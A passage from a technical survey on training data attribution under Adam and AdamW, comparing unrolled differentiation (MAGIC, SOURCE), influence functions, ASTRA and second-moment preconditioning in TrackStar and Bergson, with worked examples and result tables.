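| LoRA | 50% | 1.764 | 1.810 |
| LoRA | 80% | 1.859 | 1.872 |

AdamW-influence does better every time, although the smallest difference is within the variation between runs. The results include no random baseline, so they don't show how much either score improves on choosing examples at random.

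### How the effect of a batch develops

In *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW*, Liu and Li (2026) studied delayed effects more directly. They started pairs of runs from the same weights and moments, gave each run a different gradient at one step, then trained both on the same later batches. They derived the same transition matrix as Deng and colleagues and measured the difference in query loss at each later step.

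Their clearest test used artificial models with 512 weights and quadratic losses. They constructed sets of gradient changes with exactly the same immediate effect on the query loss, so a one-step score could not rank them. The changes differed in their largest effect over the next 32 steps. Propagating them through the transition matrices ranked these later effects almost perfectly, with median Spearman correlations of 0.993 for a fixed query loss and 1.000 for one that changed during the run.

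They also changed the weights, m and v one at a time. The largest effects came after about 6 steps for the weights, 16 for m and 26 for v. When they adjusted the changes so that the weights first moved in the same way, raising β₁ or β₂ delayed the peak effect.

Experiments on small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of labelled colour images, used the gradients of real batches and followed the effects of removing an example for 12 steps. Linear propagation ranked the largest effects with median correlations of 0.888 for a convolutional network and 0.762 for a multilayer perceptron, compared with 0.545 and 0.566 for the exact one-step change in loss. The one-step change involved no linear approximation, so its lower accuracy must come from leaving out the later steps.

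Liu and Li then tested Pythia, a family of open language models, at three sizes from 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. After 500 AdamW updates, they followed eight candidate changes for eight steps on each of three datasets. The median rank correlations were between 0.714 and 0.833 across sizes, and the linear estimate gave the correct sign for the largest effect in 65 of 72 cases. They estimated the linear response by training with small versions of each change, without computing the transition matrices. The experiment tests whether the response is roughly linear, but not whether the approximations in AdamW-influence would recover it. The correlations are also imprecise because each ranking has only eight candidates.

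All of these calculations use the later batches, which a researcher selecting data during training doesn't have yet. To see how much this matters, Liu and Li held the current state and the candidate changes fixed and drew 32 different sequences of later batches. They again matched the candidates' immediate effects. Differences between candidates accounted for 92% of the variation in peak effect for the multilayer perceptron and 70% for the convolutional network, and the choice of later batches accounted for the rest.

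Much of the delayed effect is therefore already determined when the batch arrives, but predicting it is harder. Repeating the current transition matrix, as if every later step were the same, ranked the candidates' average peak effects with correlations of 0.941 and 0.755 in the two image networks. In the quadratic models, the correlation was −0.066, no better than guessing, so the current step can be a poor model of later ones even when the loss is smooth.

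### Differentiating through the whole run

AdamW-influence approximates the Hessian and usually keeps only a fraction of the model's weights. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids both approximations by computing the derivative of the training run exactly. It gives every training example a weight of 1 in the training loss and differentiates the final query loss with respect to these example weights. Reducing one example's weight to 0 would remove that example from every step that used it.

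The calculation has the same structure as the backward recurrence for one query. It starts from the query gradient at the final parameters and moves back one update at a time, with m and v included in the state. At each step it records how the query loss would respond to a change in each batch example's weight. Automatic differentiation supplies exact Hessian-vector products, so the program doesn't need to build a transition matrix.

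The backward pass uses the training states in reverse order, so they must be stored or recomputed. For GPT-2, the weights and both moments take about 1.5 GB per step in 32-bit precision, or 1.5 TB for 1,000 steps. MAGIC uses the REPLAY algorithm, which keeps a small number of states and recomputes the others. For a run of n steps, it stores on the order of log n states and performs about n + n log n training steps.

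Ilyas and Engstrom report that, in practice, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation per query as training the model. One backward pass scores every training example for one query, whereas replaying the run without an example measures that example's effect on every query. MAGIC is therefore most useful when there are few queries and many training examples. AdamW-influence needs only one backward pass for all queries, but it relies on approximations.

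Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random subsets of the training data and retraining with the same starting weights and data order. They then calculated the linear datamodelling score, which is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual query losses across subsets. With 1% of the data removed, the score was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma 2B, a language model fine-tuned with LoRA. Two existing attribution methods reached at most 0.25 on the image classifier and did no better than guessing on Gemma.

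These figures aren't directly comparable to the 0.665 for AdamW-influence on Llama. Removing 1% of Gemma's roughly 300,000 training examples takes out about 3,000 at once, while Deng and colleagues predicted the effect of removing one. Ilyas and Engstrom also seem to have trained the image classifier with SGD and momentum, so only their language-model experiments test Adam.

MAGIC's experiments on Gemma and GPT-2 used a modified Adam. Adam's update becomes very sensitive to v̂ when v̂ is close to zero, and over many steps this can make the derivative explode. The researchers therefore added a constant inside the square root during training, 10⁻⁶ for Gemma and 10⁻⁸ for GPT-2. For Gemma, this keeps the denominator above 10⁻³, so weights with much smaller gradients train almost as they would under SGD with momentum. MAGIC's derivative is exact for this modified optimiser, but its accuracy may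 not carry over to a model trained with standard Adam.

In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed to score many queries. The backward calculation is linear in the query gradient, so one pass can give each example's effect on a weighted sum of queries, such as the average loss over 100 queries. To estimate scores for individual queries, they choose a small number of informative combinations, run one backward pass for each, and add a forward pass that shows how each query relates to the result. This works well only if the queries' scores have enough in common for a few combinations to capture them.

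In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested exact differentiation on a 152-million-parameter language model they trained with AdamW on web text and arithmetic. They continued training for 100 steps from each of four saved checkpoints and removed 1% of the new text blocks in 48 different ways. The median linear datamodelling score was at least 0.99 in three of these 100-step windows and 0.86 in the fourth, where the model was starting to solve the test problems. On the same subsets, a plain inner product of gradients at one checkpoint scored close to zero. The inner product ignores both Adam and the later steps, so the comparison doesn't show how much each omission contributed to the low score. Over a full run of 30,518 steps with a smaller model, the derivative overflowed, and limiting its size did not restore useful predictions.

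The accurate scores were also specific to one run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimiser and scored the same blocks again, the rankings had correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Broader patterns recurred. In the short windows, worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were more than twice as common among the most helpful and most harmful 5% of blocks as in the training data overall, while web text was rare in both groups until the model had mastered the task.

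## Expanding around the final weights

The influence function, an older score from statistics, needs only the final weights and the training data, whereas unrolling needs the learning rates, batches and intermediate weights of a run. It is derived from a Taylor expansion of the training loss around its minimum, which does not involve the optimiser. Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017.

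### The classical influence function

Let J(θ) be the average loss over N training examples, θ* its minimum and H its Hessian there. The gradient of J is zero at the minimum, so the second-order expansion has no first-order term:

J(θ* + δ) ≈ J(θ*) + ½ δᵀHδ

Removing an example z* subtracts (1/N) ℓ(z*; θ) from this loss. Write g for the gradient of z* at θ*. When the weights move by δ, the subtracted part changes by about (1/N) g·δ, so the new minimum is where ½ δᵀHδ − (1/N) g·δ is smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives Hδ = g/N. The shift and the influence score are therefore

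δ = (1/N) H⁻¹g  and  (1/N) ∇L(θ*)·H⁻¹g

The inverse Hessian makes the shift large in directions where the loss curves only slightly, because little pulls the weights back.

For example, fitting a single weight to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the loss ½(θ − x)² gives their mean, 4. H is 1, and the gradient of the example 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts a shift of −1.5 if that example is removed. The true shift is −2, because the mean of the other three numbers is 2. The error comes from ignoring the removed example's curvature, which is a quarter of the total here but would be a thousandth with 1,000 examples. Any optimiser that reaches the minimum ends at 4 with the example and at 2 without it, so the choice of optimiser cannot affect the true shift.

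Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, list the assumptions behind this: a minimum exists, it is unique, and training finds it. The Hessian must also be invertible, and the shift must be small enough for the expansion to hold. Neural networks rarely satisfy all of these. In practice, researchers evaluate the formula at whatever weights training ended with and add a constant to the diagonal of H. This addition, called damping, makes H invertible and limits the shift in nearly flat directions.

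### Why the preconditioner cancels

The unrolled response shows how the optimiser drops out. Suppose that the loss is quadratic, the preconditioner P is fixed, every step uses the whole training set, and g stays the same throughout. Let δₖ be the shift after k steps of training without the example. The missing gradient adds ηPg/N to the shift at every step, while the curvature of the loss pulls it back:

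δₖ = δₖ₋₁ − ηPHδₖ₋₁ + ηPg/N

The shift stops changing when PHδ = Pg/N. P cancels, which leaves the classical formula, δ = H⁻¹g/N. Any P with positive entries gives this limit, provided the steps are small enough for training to converge. Momentum does not change the limit either, because the average gradient settles at zero at the minimum.

Before the limit, P does matter. If H is also diagonal, N times the shift in one weight after K steps is

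(1 − (1 − ηph)ᴷ) g/h

where p and h are that weight's entries in P and H. The table gives this response for g = 1, η = 0.01 and K = 1,000.

| Curvature h | SGD, p = 1 | Preconditioned, p = 100 | Limit, g/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 952 | 10,000 |

At a curvature of 0.01, the preconditioned run has settled, but SGD is less than a tenth of the way to the limit. SGD would need about 30,000 steps to come within 5% of it, and the preconditioned run needs about 300. At a curvature of 0.0001, neither has settled, and both responses are close to ηKpg, the one-step estimate with a frozen preconditioner summed over K steps. The one-step score and the classical influence function are therefore the two extremes of one formula, and the response along a direction moves from the first to the second as training continues.

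P determines which directions have settled, so it can change how training examples rank. Suppose two weights both have a curvature of 0.01, p is 1 for the first and 100 for the second, and the query gradient is (1, 1). Before division by N, the limiting score is 200 for an example with gradient (2, 0) and 100 for one with gradient (0, 1). After 1,000 steps, the scores are 19 and 100, so the ranking is reversed.

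Adam does not quite satisfy the assumptions of the cancellation argument, even on a quadratic loss. With full batches, v̂ shrinks with the gradient, so P keeps growing. With small batches, noise keeps v̂ above zero. But the coupling bias described earlier can make the average step nonzero where the average gradient is zero, so Adam may settle slightly away from the minimum.

### Training length as a form of damping

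Bae and colleagues replace the finite-training formula with a simpler one that behaves similarly. In matrix form, N times the shift is about

(H + P⁻¹/(ηK))⁻¹g

For SGD, P is the identity matrix, so stopping after K steps acts like damping every direction by 1/(ηK). This gives a value for a constant that researchers otherwise have to tune. For Adam, each weight's damping is (√v̂ + ε)/(ηK), so weights with a history of large gradients are damped more.

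In the example with a curvature of 0.01, the simpler formula gives 9.1 for SGD and 90.9 for the preconditioned run, compared with exact responses of 9.5 and 100. For small steps, the formula always underestimates the response, by at most about 23%. As K grows, the damping, which is the only part of the formula that still depends on the preconditioner, disappears.

### AdamW's weight decay prevents the cancellation

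With AdamW, the preconditioner affects the response however long training lasts. AdamW applies weight decay outside the division by √v̂ + ε, so with P frozen the weights stop moving only when

P∇J(θ) + λθ = 0

Multiplying by P⁻¹ gives ∇J(θ) + λP⁻¹θ = 0. This is the condition for a minimum of J(θ) + (λ/2) θᵀP⁻¹θ, which penalises each weight in proportion to its √v̂ + ε. Repeating the derivation of the influence function at this point gives

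δ = (1/N) (H + λP⁻¹)⁻¹g

L2 regularisation puts the decay inside the loss, so the weights stop moving when P(∇J(θ) + λθ) = 0. P therefore cancels, and the response is (H + λI)⁻¹g/N. The table compares the two responses, again multiplied by N, for weights with g = 1, h = 0.01 and λ = 0.1.

| Weight decay | Weight with p = 1 | Weight with p = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Inside the loss | 9.1 | 9.1 |
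| AdamW | 9.1 | 90.9 |

A score with uniform damping of 0.1 would therefore underestimate AdamW's response tenfold for the second weight.

Freezing P is a mild simplification here. At AdamW's resting point the average gradient is not zero, so removing an example changes √v̂ slightly. If the noise in the gradient stays the same, the change in √v̂ alters the derivative of the average step by a fraction of about (λθ)². For a weight of 0.05 with λ = 0.1, that is 0.0025%.

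Weight decay and training length combine simply, because both act through P⁻¹. After K steps, N times the shift is about

(H + (λ + 1/(ηK)) P⁻¹)⁻¹g

The decay matters when λ is not small compared with 1/(ηK). Bae and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and a weight decay of 0.01. After 1,000 steps at that rate, 1/(ηK) is 33, or 3,300 times λ, so leaving out the decay would make almost no difference. The two terms become equal after 1/(ηλ) steps, which is about 3.3 million at these settings. With a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and a decay of 0.1, they are equal after about 33,000 steps, which a long pretraining run can exceed.

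### SOURCE: dividing the run into segments

The finite-training formula treats the gradient, Hessian and preconditioner as constant, which is unrealistic for a whole run. Bae and colleagues' method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats these quantities as constant only within each one. It estimates each segment's average gradient and Hessian from saved checkpoints.

For a segment of K steps, SOURCE computes two things. One is the shift from removing the example during that segment,

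r = (1/N) (I − exp(−ηKPH)) H⁻¹g

The other is the matrix exp(−ηKPH), which gives the share of an earlier shift that remains after the segment. SOURCE multiplies each segment's r by the matrices of all later segments, adds up the results and takes the inner product of the sum with the query gradient.

Take the weight with a curvature of 0.01 again, and suppose that training has two consecutive segments of 1,000 steps. Under SGD, an example used only in the first segment causes a response of 9.5, and 90% of that response remains after the second. With p = 100, the response after the first segment is 100, but less than 0.01% of it remains after the second. In this direction, the preconditioned run responds more strongly to recent data and retains almost none of the effect of older data. The classical formula cannot distinguish between the two segments.

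Unlike step-by-step AdamW unrolling, SOURCE freezes the denominator and does not track m and v. It also averages over possible batch orders, so it estimates the typical effect of an example in a segment rather than its effect at a particular step.

Bae and colleagues approximate H with EK-FAC, which treats layers separately and builds each layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its errors. This makes it easy to compute H⁻¹ and functions such as exp(−ηKH). Adam's preconditioner rescales individual weights, so KH no longer has this structure. For models trained with AdamW, they therefore keep EK-FAC for H⁻¹g but use only the diagonal of the Hessian in the exponential.

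This shortcut can be inaccurate when weights interact. Suppose two weights each have a second derivative of 1 and their cross-derivative is 0.99. The curvature is 1.99 when both weights rise by the same amount, but only 0.01 when one rises and the other falls by the same amount. With P = I and ηK = 10, the true response to a gradient of length 1 in the second direction is 9.5. The shortcut's estimate is 100, because the diagonal contains only the value 1, which makes the exponential nearly zero, as if training had already converged in that direction.

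### How well SOURCE predicts retraining

Bae and colleagues evaluated SOURCE with the linear datamodelling score, using 100 random subsets that each contained half of the training data. They retrained on each subset with several random seeds and averaged the results. The table gives scores for a multilayer perceptron trained on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. The last column averages each method's scores over ten trained models.

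| Method | One model | Ten models |
|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Classical influence function | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE with averaged weights | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

HYDRA unrolls every step but sets the later Hessians to zero, so its low score suggests that it matters how later training changes the effect of earlier steps. The version of SOURCE with averaged weights takes less computation because it computes only one gradient and one Hessian per segment, at the mean of that segment's checkpoints.

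This experiment used SGD with momentum, so it does not test the treatment of Adam. Bae and colleagues used AdamW in other experiments, where they fine-tuned the language model BERT on three text-classification tasks and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. SOURCE scored highest in these as well. But they did not compare it with a version without the preconditioner, so the improvement may come from the segments and the finite training length alone.

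The finite-training formula predicts that the classical influence function should do worst when training is short. To test this, Bae and colleagues trained for only three epochs on data with 30% of the labels or targets corrupted. The classical formula did worse than TracIn, and SOURCE did best. With linear models, SOURCE's advantage over the classical formula shrank as the number of epochs increased, which is what we would expect if both tend to the same limit.

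SOURCE needs several checkpoints (six in most of these experiments), the learning rates and, for Adam, the preconditioner. With six checkpoints, it takes about six times as much computation as a classical influence function with the same Hessian approximation. Bae and colleagues also warn that during the pretraining of large models, gradients and Hessians may change too quickly for a few segments to describe them.

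### ASTRA: a more accurate inverse

Both SOURCE and the classical formula depend on multiplying a vector by H⁻¹, and errors in this calculation can hide any benefit from modelling the optimiser. One standard approach finds the product by repeated correction. It starts from a guess x and repeats

x ← x + α (∇L − (G + κI)x)

where G is a Gauss–Newton approximation to H, κ is the damping and α is a step size. The result tends to (G + κI)⁻¹∇L, and its inner product with each training gradient gives that example's score.

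This procedure is gradient descent on a quadratic loss, so stopping it early has the same mathematical effect as stopping training early. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that stopping after J iterations adds about 1/(αJ) to the damping. Stopping early therefore gives stronger damping than the chosen κ, and avoiding this can take thousands of iterations. EK-FAC is much faster, but more computation does not reduce its error.

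The ASTRA method combines the two by multiplying each correction by EK-FAC's approximate inverse. If it starts from zero with α = 1 and the same damping as EK-FAC, the first iteration gives EK-FAC's answer, and later iterations remove the error. The EK-FAC matrix cancels in the limit, as P does in training, because it changes how fast each direction converges but not the value it converges to.

In most experiments, ASTRA improved on EK-FAC for both influence functions and SOURCE. Influence functions computed with ASTRA reached a linear datamodelling score of around 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 after averaging over several models. The largest gain was for a convolutional image classifier, where the averaged score rose from 0.25 to 0.6. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations.

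Wang, Nguyen and colleagues then examined which directions produced the improvement. When they restricted the calculation to high-curvature directions on two image datasets, the scores fell substantially. Accuracy kept rising with further iterations after the high-curvature directions had converged, because the low-curvature ones were still improving.

Training length and Adam's preconditioner also have the most effect in these directions. ASTRA's influence functions use the same damping for every weight, with a value derived from SOURCE. For a model trained with AdamW, a damping term of (λ + 1/(ηK))P⁻¹ would follow the training rule more closely. This term is diagonal, so including it in each iteration would add little computation, but the published experiments do not include it.

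### What the formula estimates when only the final model is available

Many people who want to study a model have only its final weights, without checkpoints, learning rates or optimiser state. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that attribution should then measure how sensitive the final model is to a training example, because the final weights are not enough to determine how much the example contributed during training. They measure this sensitivity by training the model further with and without the example, over many random batch orders, and comparing the average query loss.

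They derive influence functions as an approximation to this experiment, without assuming that training had reached a minimum. If Δ is the shift that further training on all the data would cause, the classical formula needs an extra term:

δ ≈ (1/N) (H + κI)⁻¹ (g + H_zΔ)

where H_z is the Hessian of the removed example's loss. The term H_zΔ updates the example's gradient to its expected value after further training. In the example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, suppose that training stopped at 3 instead of 4. The gradient of the example 10 is then −7, and without damping the classical formula predicts a shift of −1.75. Further training would move the weight by Δ = 1, so the corrected gradient is −6, which restores the prediction of −1.5.

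Most methods leave this term out, including those that Wei and colleagues tested. They compared attribution scores with the results of further training on four tabular datasets, an image dataset and a sentiment dataset. A plain inner product of gradients often matched those results well at first, but less well as training continued. The match for influence functions worsened less over time, but was never as close as the inner product's best. The finite-training formula predicts the inner product's early match and later decline, since the response is at first proportional to Pg and only later approaches H⁻¹g.

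On the sentiment data, they used AdamW both to fine-tune BERT and to train it further, and all the methods matched poorly. The missing preconditioner may be one reason, but it cannot be the only one, because the match was also poor for the image classifier, which they trained with SGD.

Using AdamW for this test is also a problem when the optimiser state is missing, because further training then has to start with m and v at zero. The measured sensitivity therefore partly reflects a restart that was not part of the original run.

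### Random training runs and many minima

Even with complete records, a single run may be a poor guide to an example's general effect, because the starting weights and batch order are random. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) propose estimating how removing an example changes the whole distribution of possible outcomes. In a small regression task, they found an example whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs, so a score based on the average effect would have ranked it too low.

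They also prove a result about the classical formula that does not require a unique minimum. Suppose SGD runs with suitably shrinking learning rates and ends at a local minimum. Under further conditions, including that the example's gradient has no component in flat directions, the unrolled response tends to H⁺g plus a shift in the flat directions. H⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of H, which inverts H where there is curvature and gives zero where there is none. The shift depends on the history of the run, so the final weights alone do not determine it.

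On a regression dataset, the predictions from unrolling and from the classical formula reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. The query gradient had almost no component in the flat directions, so the missing part of the response hardly affected the predictions.

The theorem covers only SGD, and Adam can end at a different minimum from the same starting point. For example, suppose the training loss is ½(θ₁ + 3θ₂ − 10)² and both weights start at zero. Every point on the line θ₁ + 3θ₂ = 10 is a minimum. The gradient for θ₂ is always three times that for θ₁, so SGD moves the weights in the ratio 1 to 3 and ends at (1, 3). Adam divides out this factor of three and moves both weights equally (ignoring ε), so it ends at (2.5, 2.5).

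If removing an example lowers the target from 10 to 9, the parameters shift by (−0.1, −0.3) under SGD and (−0.25, −0.25) under Adam. The pseudo-inverse always gives a shift in the ratio 1 to 3, so its direction is right only for SGD. This does not matter if the query loss depends only on θ₁ + 3θ₂, because P cancels where the training loss is curved and that sum falls by 1 under both optimisers. If the query loss depends on θ₁ alone, it is also affected by movement along the flat direction, where P does not cancel, and θ₁ changes two and a half times as much under Adam as under SGD.

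A neural network can also have separate minima with different Hessians and gradients. The optimiser then affects the score through which minimum it reaches, even though P does not appear in the classical formula. Removing an example may also send training to a different minimum, which an expansion around the original one cannot predict. In a second theorem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat the final weights as random draws from all the lowest minima, but they assume that the removed example has the same loss at each of them. This assumption excludes examples whose removal would favour one minimum over another.

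Averaging scores over several runs helps with part of this problem, as it did for the classical influence function on FashionMNIST. For a model trained with Adam, the additional runs should also use Adam, because SGD runs may end at minima that Adam rarely reaches.

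## Using stored second moments in large language models

An influence function for a model with billions of weights needs an estimate of the inverse Hessian, and most estimates require another pass over the training data. Adam already computes a related quantity, the second moment v, which has one number per weight. Training code usually saves v with each checkpoint so that an interrupted run can resume. Several attribution methods therefore divide gradients by √v̂ before comparing them. Some divide only the training gradient, while others also divide the query gradient, so their scores mean different things.

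### Dividing one gradient or both

Write q for the query gradient and g for a training example's gradient. Dividing only g gives the frozen-preconditioner score for a single Adam step. Ignoring ε and constants such as the learning rate, this is

Σ qⱼgⱼ/√v̂ⱼ, summed over the weights j

LESS and *OptiSelect* both divide this way.

Dividing both gradients gives

Σ qⱼgⱼ/v̂ⱼ

This score has the form of the classical influence function, q·H⁻¹g, with H replaced by a diagonal matrix that uses v̂ as a rough substitute for H's diagonal. It does not describe an Adam update, because Adam never divides a step by v̂.

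The two scores can rank examples differently. The earlier example B has gradient (0.5, 0.4), and a new example C has gradient (10, 0.1). As before, the query gradient is (1, 1) and √v̂ is (2, 0.1).

| Score | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| No division | 0.9 | 10.1 |
| Training gradient divided by √v̂ | 4.25 | 6 |
| Both gradients divided by √v̂ | 40.1 | 12.5 |

Dividing once gives the second weight 20 times the importance of the first, but C still ranks highest because its gradient for the first weight is large. Dividing twice raises the factor to 400, and B then ranks highest.

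The finite-training formula in the previous section helps in choosing between one division and two. The response to a removed example is at first proportional to Pg and approaches H⁻¹g as training continues, so one division suits a recent step or a short run. Two divisions suit directions in which training has converged, provided that v̂ is roughly proportional to the curvature.

Some software has to scale the training and query gradients in the same way, for instance to compute a cosine. In that case, dividing each gradient by the fourth root of Adam's second-moment estimate v̂ gives the same inner product as dividing only one of them by √v̂.

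### Why v is a rough measure of curvature

Squared gradients are related to curvature, but the relationship depends on how well the model's probabilities match the data. In the earlier example of a model that gives one of two answers a probability of 0.9, the curvature (the second derivative with respect to the raw output) is 0.09. The squared gradient is 0.01 when that answer is correct and 0.81 when it is wrong. If the answer is correct 90% of the time, the squared gradient averages 0.09, the same as the curvature, but at other rates the two differ.

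It also depends on squaring each example's gradient separately, whereas Adam averages the gradients over the batch and then squares the result. If the gradients for one weight have mean μ and variance σ² across examples, the average squared gradient is μ² + σ² for single examples but μ² + σ²/B for batches of B independent examples.

If the mean gradient μ were zero for every weight, a larger batch would shrink all of v by the same factor and leave rankings unchanged. But suppose two weights both have an average squared per-example gradient of 1, with a mean gradient of 0 for the first and 0.1 for the second. With batches of 1,024, v is about 0.001 for the first weight and 0.011 for the second. Using v to estimate curvature would therefore give the second weight about 11 times the curvature of the first, although their average squared per-example gradients are equal.

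The running average adds noise. If a weight's gradients are independent and normally distributed around zero, the typical error in v late in training is about 3% at β₂ = 0.999 and 23% at β₂ = 0.95. Dividing by √v twice passes all of this error on to the weight's term in the score, and dividing once passes on about half.

Finally, v does not capture interactions between weights. In the earlier example of two weights with second derivatives of 1 and a cross-derivative of 0.99, the inverse Hessian multiplies a gradient in the flattest direction by 100, while an inverse built from the diagonal alone multiplies it by 1.

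### TrackStar

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, took the correction from fine-tuning to the scale of pretraining. Their method, TrackStar, searched all 365 million passages that they had used to train a model with eight billion parameters. It processes every gradient in four steps:

1. Divide each entry by √V, where V is the second-moment estimate from the training optimiser.
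2. Compress the result to 65,536 numbers by random projection.
3. Multiply by R^(−1/2), where R is a matrix of products between the compressed entries, summed over examples.
4. Divide by the vector's length.

The score is the inner product of the two processed gradients. The first step divides both the query gradient and the training gradient by √V, so the score divides by V overall and can be interpreted as a curvature correction. Chang and colleagues write that dividing by √V is equivalent to using the diagonal of a Gauss–Newton matrix, which is true of the two divisions together. They also suggest that the correction follows the training process more faithfully, but this would justify only one division. They describe a simplified version of their method as corresponding to LESS, although LESS does not divide the query gradient.

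The optimiser was Adafactor, a relative of Adam that can save memory by storing only the row and column averages of each weight matrix's squared gradients. The batch size was 1,024, so V differs from the per-example average in their definition, as explained above.

The first and third steps partly duplicate each other. Let D be the diagonal matrix with entries 1/√V, and let F be the matrix of gradient products before any division. Without compression, R is DFD, so the two steps together give

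D R⁻¹ D = D (D⁻¹F⁻¹D⁻¹) D = F⁻¹

and V cancels. With compression, V still matters because it affects which parts of the gradient survive. Dividing first shrinks unusually large entries, which would otherwise cause much of the projection error.

The researchers tested the steps on 5,415 factual queries, such as which country a college is in. For each fact, every method ranked 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. One measure, mean reciprocal rank, averages 1 divided by the rank of the first sentence that states the fact. The other, which they call the tail-patch score, is the rise in the probability of the right answer after one more training step on a retrieved sentence, averaged over the top ten sentences.

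| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain inner product | 0.064 | +0.35% |
| Unit length only | 0.266 | +0.65% |
| Unit length and √V | 0.300 | +0.71% |
| Unit length and R | 0.290 | +0.85% |
| Unit length, √V and R | 0.295 | +0.87% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% |
| BM25, a keyword search | 0.592 | +0.41% |

Scaling to unit length helps most. Dividing by √V alone gives a modest improvement but adds very little when R is also used, as expected from the cancellation. The full TrackStar method does better because it mixes in a second R computed from the queries. This reduces the weight of features that all the queries share, such as the wording of the question template.

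Keyword search was much better at finding sentences that state the fact, but training on those sentences raised the answer's probability less than half as much. Even the sentences the dataset marks as stating the fact scored only +0.52%. A passage can therefore influence an answer without containing it, for instance by making a common name or nationality more likely.

The tail-patch score measures the effect of one optimiser step from the final weights, which a single division by √V should predict. Chang and colleagues did not test dividing by √V only once, so their results support using V but do not show which of its two meanings is more useful.

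### Stored second moments in Bergson

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library of the same name, which includes the first public implementation of TrackStar. The library can estimate second moments from a sample of the training data or load them from a saved optimiser file. According to its programming reference, it can load files from Adam, AdamW, Adafactor and an 8-bit version of Adam.

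The library's explanation for the division has changed. EleutherAI's early description, *Tracing the memory of neural nets with data attribution*, presents it as a way to mimic popular optimisers. Bergson's later documentation page, *Gradient Preprocessing*, treats 1/√v as an approximation to H^(−1/2) and requires the same division for query and training gradients. A user who follows the later page gets the curvature score, not the effect of an Adam step.

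A table in Bergson's *Influence Functions & Preconditioners* lists the optimiser state beside several other curvature approximations and shows roughly how many numbers each would need for a 768 by 3,072 weight matrix.

| Approximation | Numbers stored | Links between weights |
|---|---|---|
| Adafactor state | 3,840 | None |
| Adam state | 2.4 million | None |
| K-FAC, TK-FAC or Shampoo | 10 million | Through one matrix for rows and one for columns |
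| EK-FAC | 12.4 million | As for K-FAC, with a corrected scale for each direction |
| All gradient products | 5.6 trillion | All pairs |
| All products after projection to 1,024 numbers | 1 million | All pairs of projected numbers |

Anyone who has the optimiser state file can estimate v without another pass over the data. Many published models come without the optimiser state. One exception is *GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2 with checkpoints and optimizer state*, which provides AdamW's full state every 291 steps of a 1,746-step run.

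Such files contain v without bias correction. The missing factor is the same for every weight at a given checkpoint, so it doesn't affect rankings there except through ε. But with β₂ = 0.999, the stored v is 25% of its corrected value at the first checkpoint (step 291) and 83% at the last (step 1,746). If a researcher divided both gradients by the square root of the uncorrected v and added the inner products across checkpoints, the first checkpoint would count 3.3 times too much relative to the last.

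Quirke and colleagues compared four methods by fine-tuning GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retraining it 400 times on different subsets. The average linear datamodelling score over 50 queries was 0.983 for MAGIC, 0.387 for SOURCE, 0.257 for EK-FAC and 0.184 for TrackStar. TrackStar had to compress each layer's gradient to 1,024 numbers, whereas EK-FAC used the whole gradient. The test also adds up the scores of many examples, which may disadvantage TrackStar because it scales each gradient to unit length and so discards its size. Because of these differences, the result doesn't show how much accuracy is due to v.

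The researchers recommend the method closest to full unrolling that available compute allows. They still recommend TrackStar for very large datasets with many queries, because it can store compressed gradients once and reuse them.

### Why random projection must follow the division

Storing a full gradient of eight billion numbers for each of TrackStar's 365 million passages would take about 12 million terabytes. Random projection reduces each gradient to k numbers by multiplying it by the same random matrix. Inner products between the projected gradients approximate those between the full gradients, with a typical error of about 1/√k times the product of the two full gradients' norms. For k = 65,536, 1/√k is 0.4%, but TrackStar uses a faster, less accurate projection that compresses the rows and columns of each gradient matrix separately, and stores the results in an 87-terabyte index.

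Division by √v̂ has to come before projection because the projected numbers no longer correspond to individual weights. If the projection adds the two entries of a gradient, and √v̂ is again (2, 0.1), the first entry can no longer be divided by 2 and the second by 0.1, because only their sum is left.

| Gradient | Projected without division | Divided by √v̂, then projected |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 1 |
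| (0, 2) | 2 | 20 |

Both gradients project to 2, so no later operation can produce 1 for one and 20 for the other. The order of division and projection matters for either meaning of the score. To estimate the effect of an Adam step, one can divide only the training gradient and then project both gradients with the same matrix.

Bergson's documentation gives a different reason for dividing early. It warns against dividing an average of several query gradients because the division is non-linear. This is mistaken for a fixed v, since dividing the average gives the same result as averaging the divided gradients. The division is non-linear only if each example's gradient also changes v, as in LESS.

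Dividing first can also slow down the projection. In a linear layer, software can project the input and error vectors without forming the gradient matrix. Adam's v prevents this shortcut for the same reason it prevents the ghost computation. Adafactor's row and column averages still allow the shortcut, because the software can rescale the input and error vectors before projecting them.

### Masking weights in dattri-LLM

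Dividing once before projection isn't enough for methods that follow an example through training, because v̂ changes at every step. AdamW-influence therefore works on random subsets of weights.

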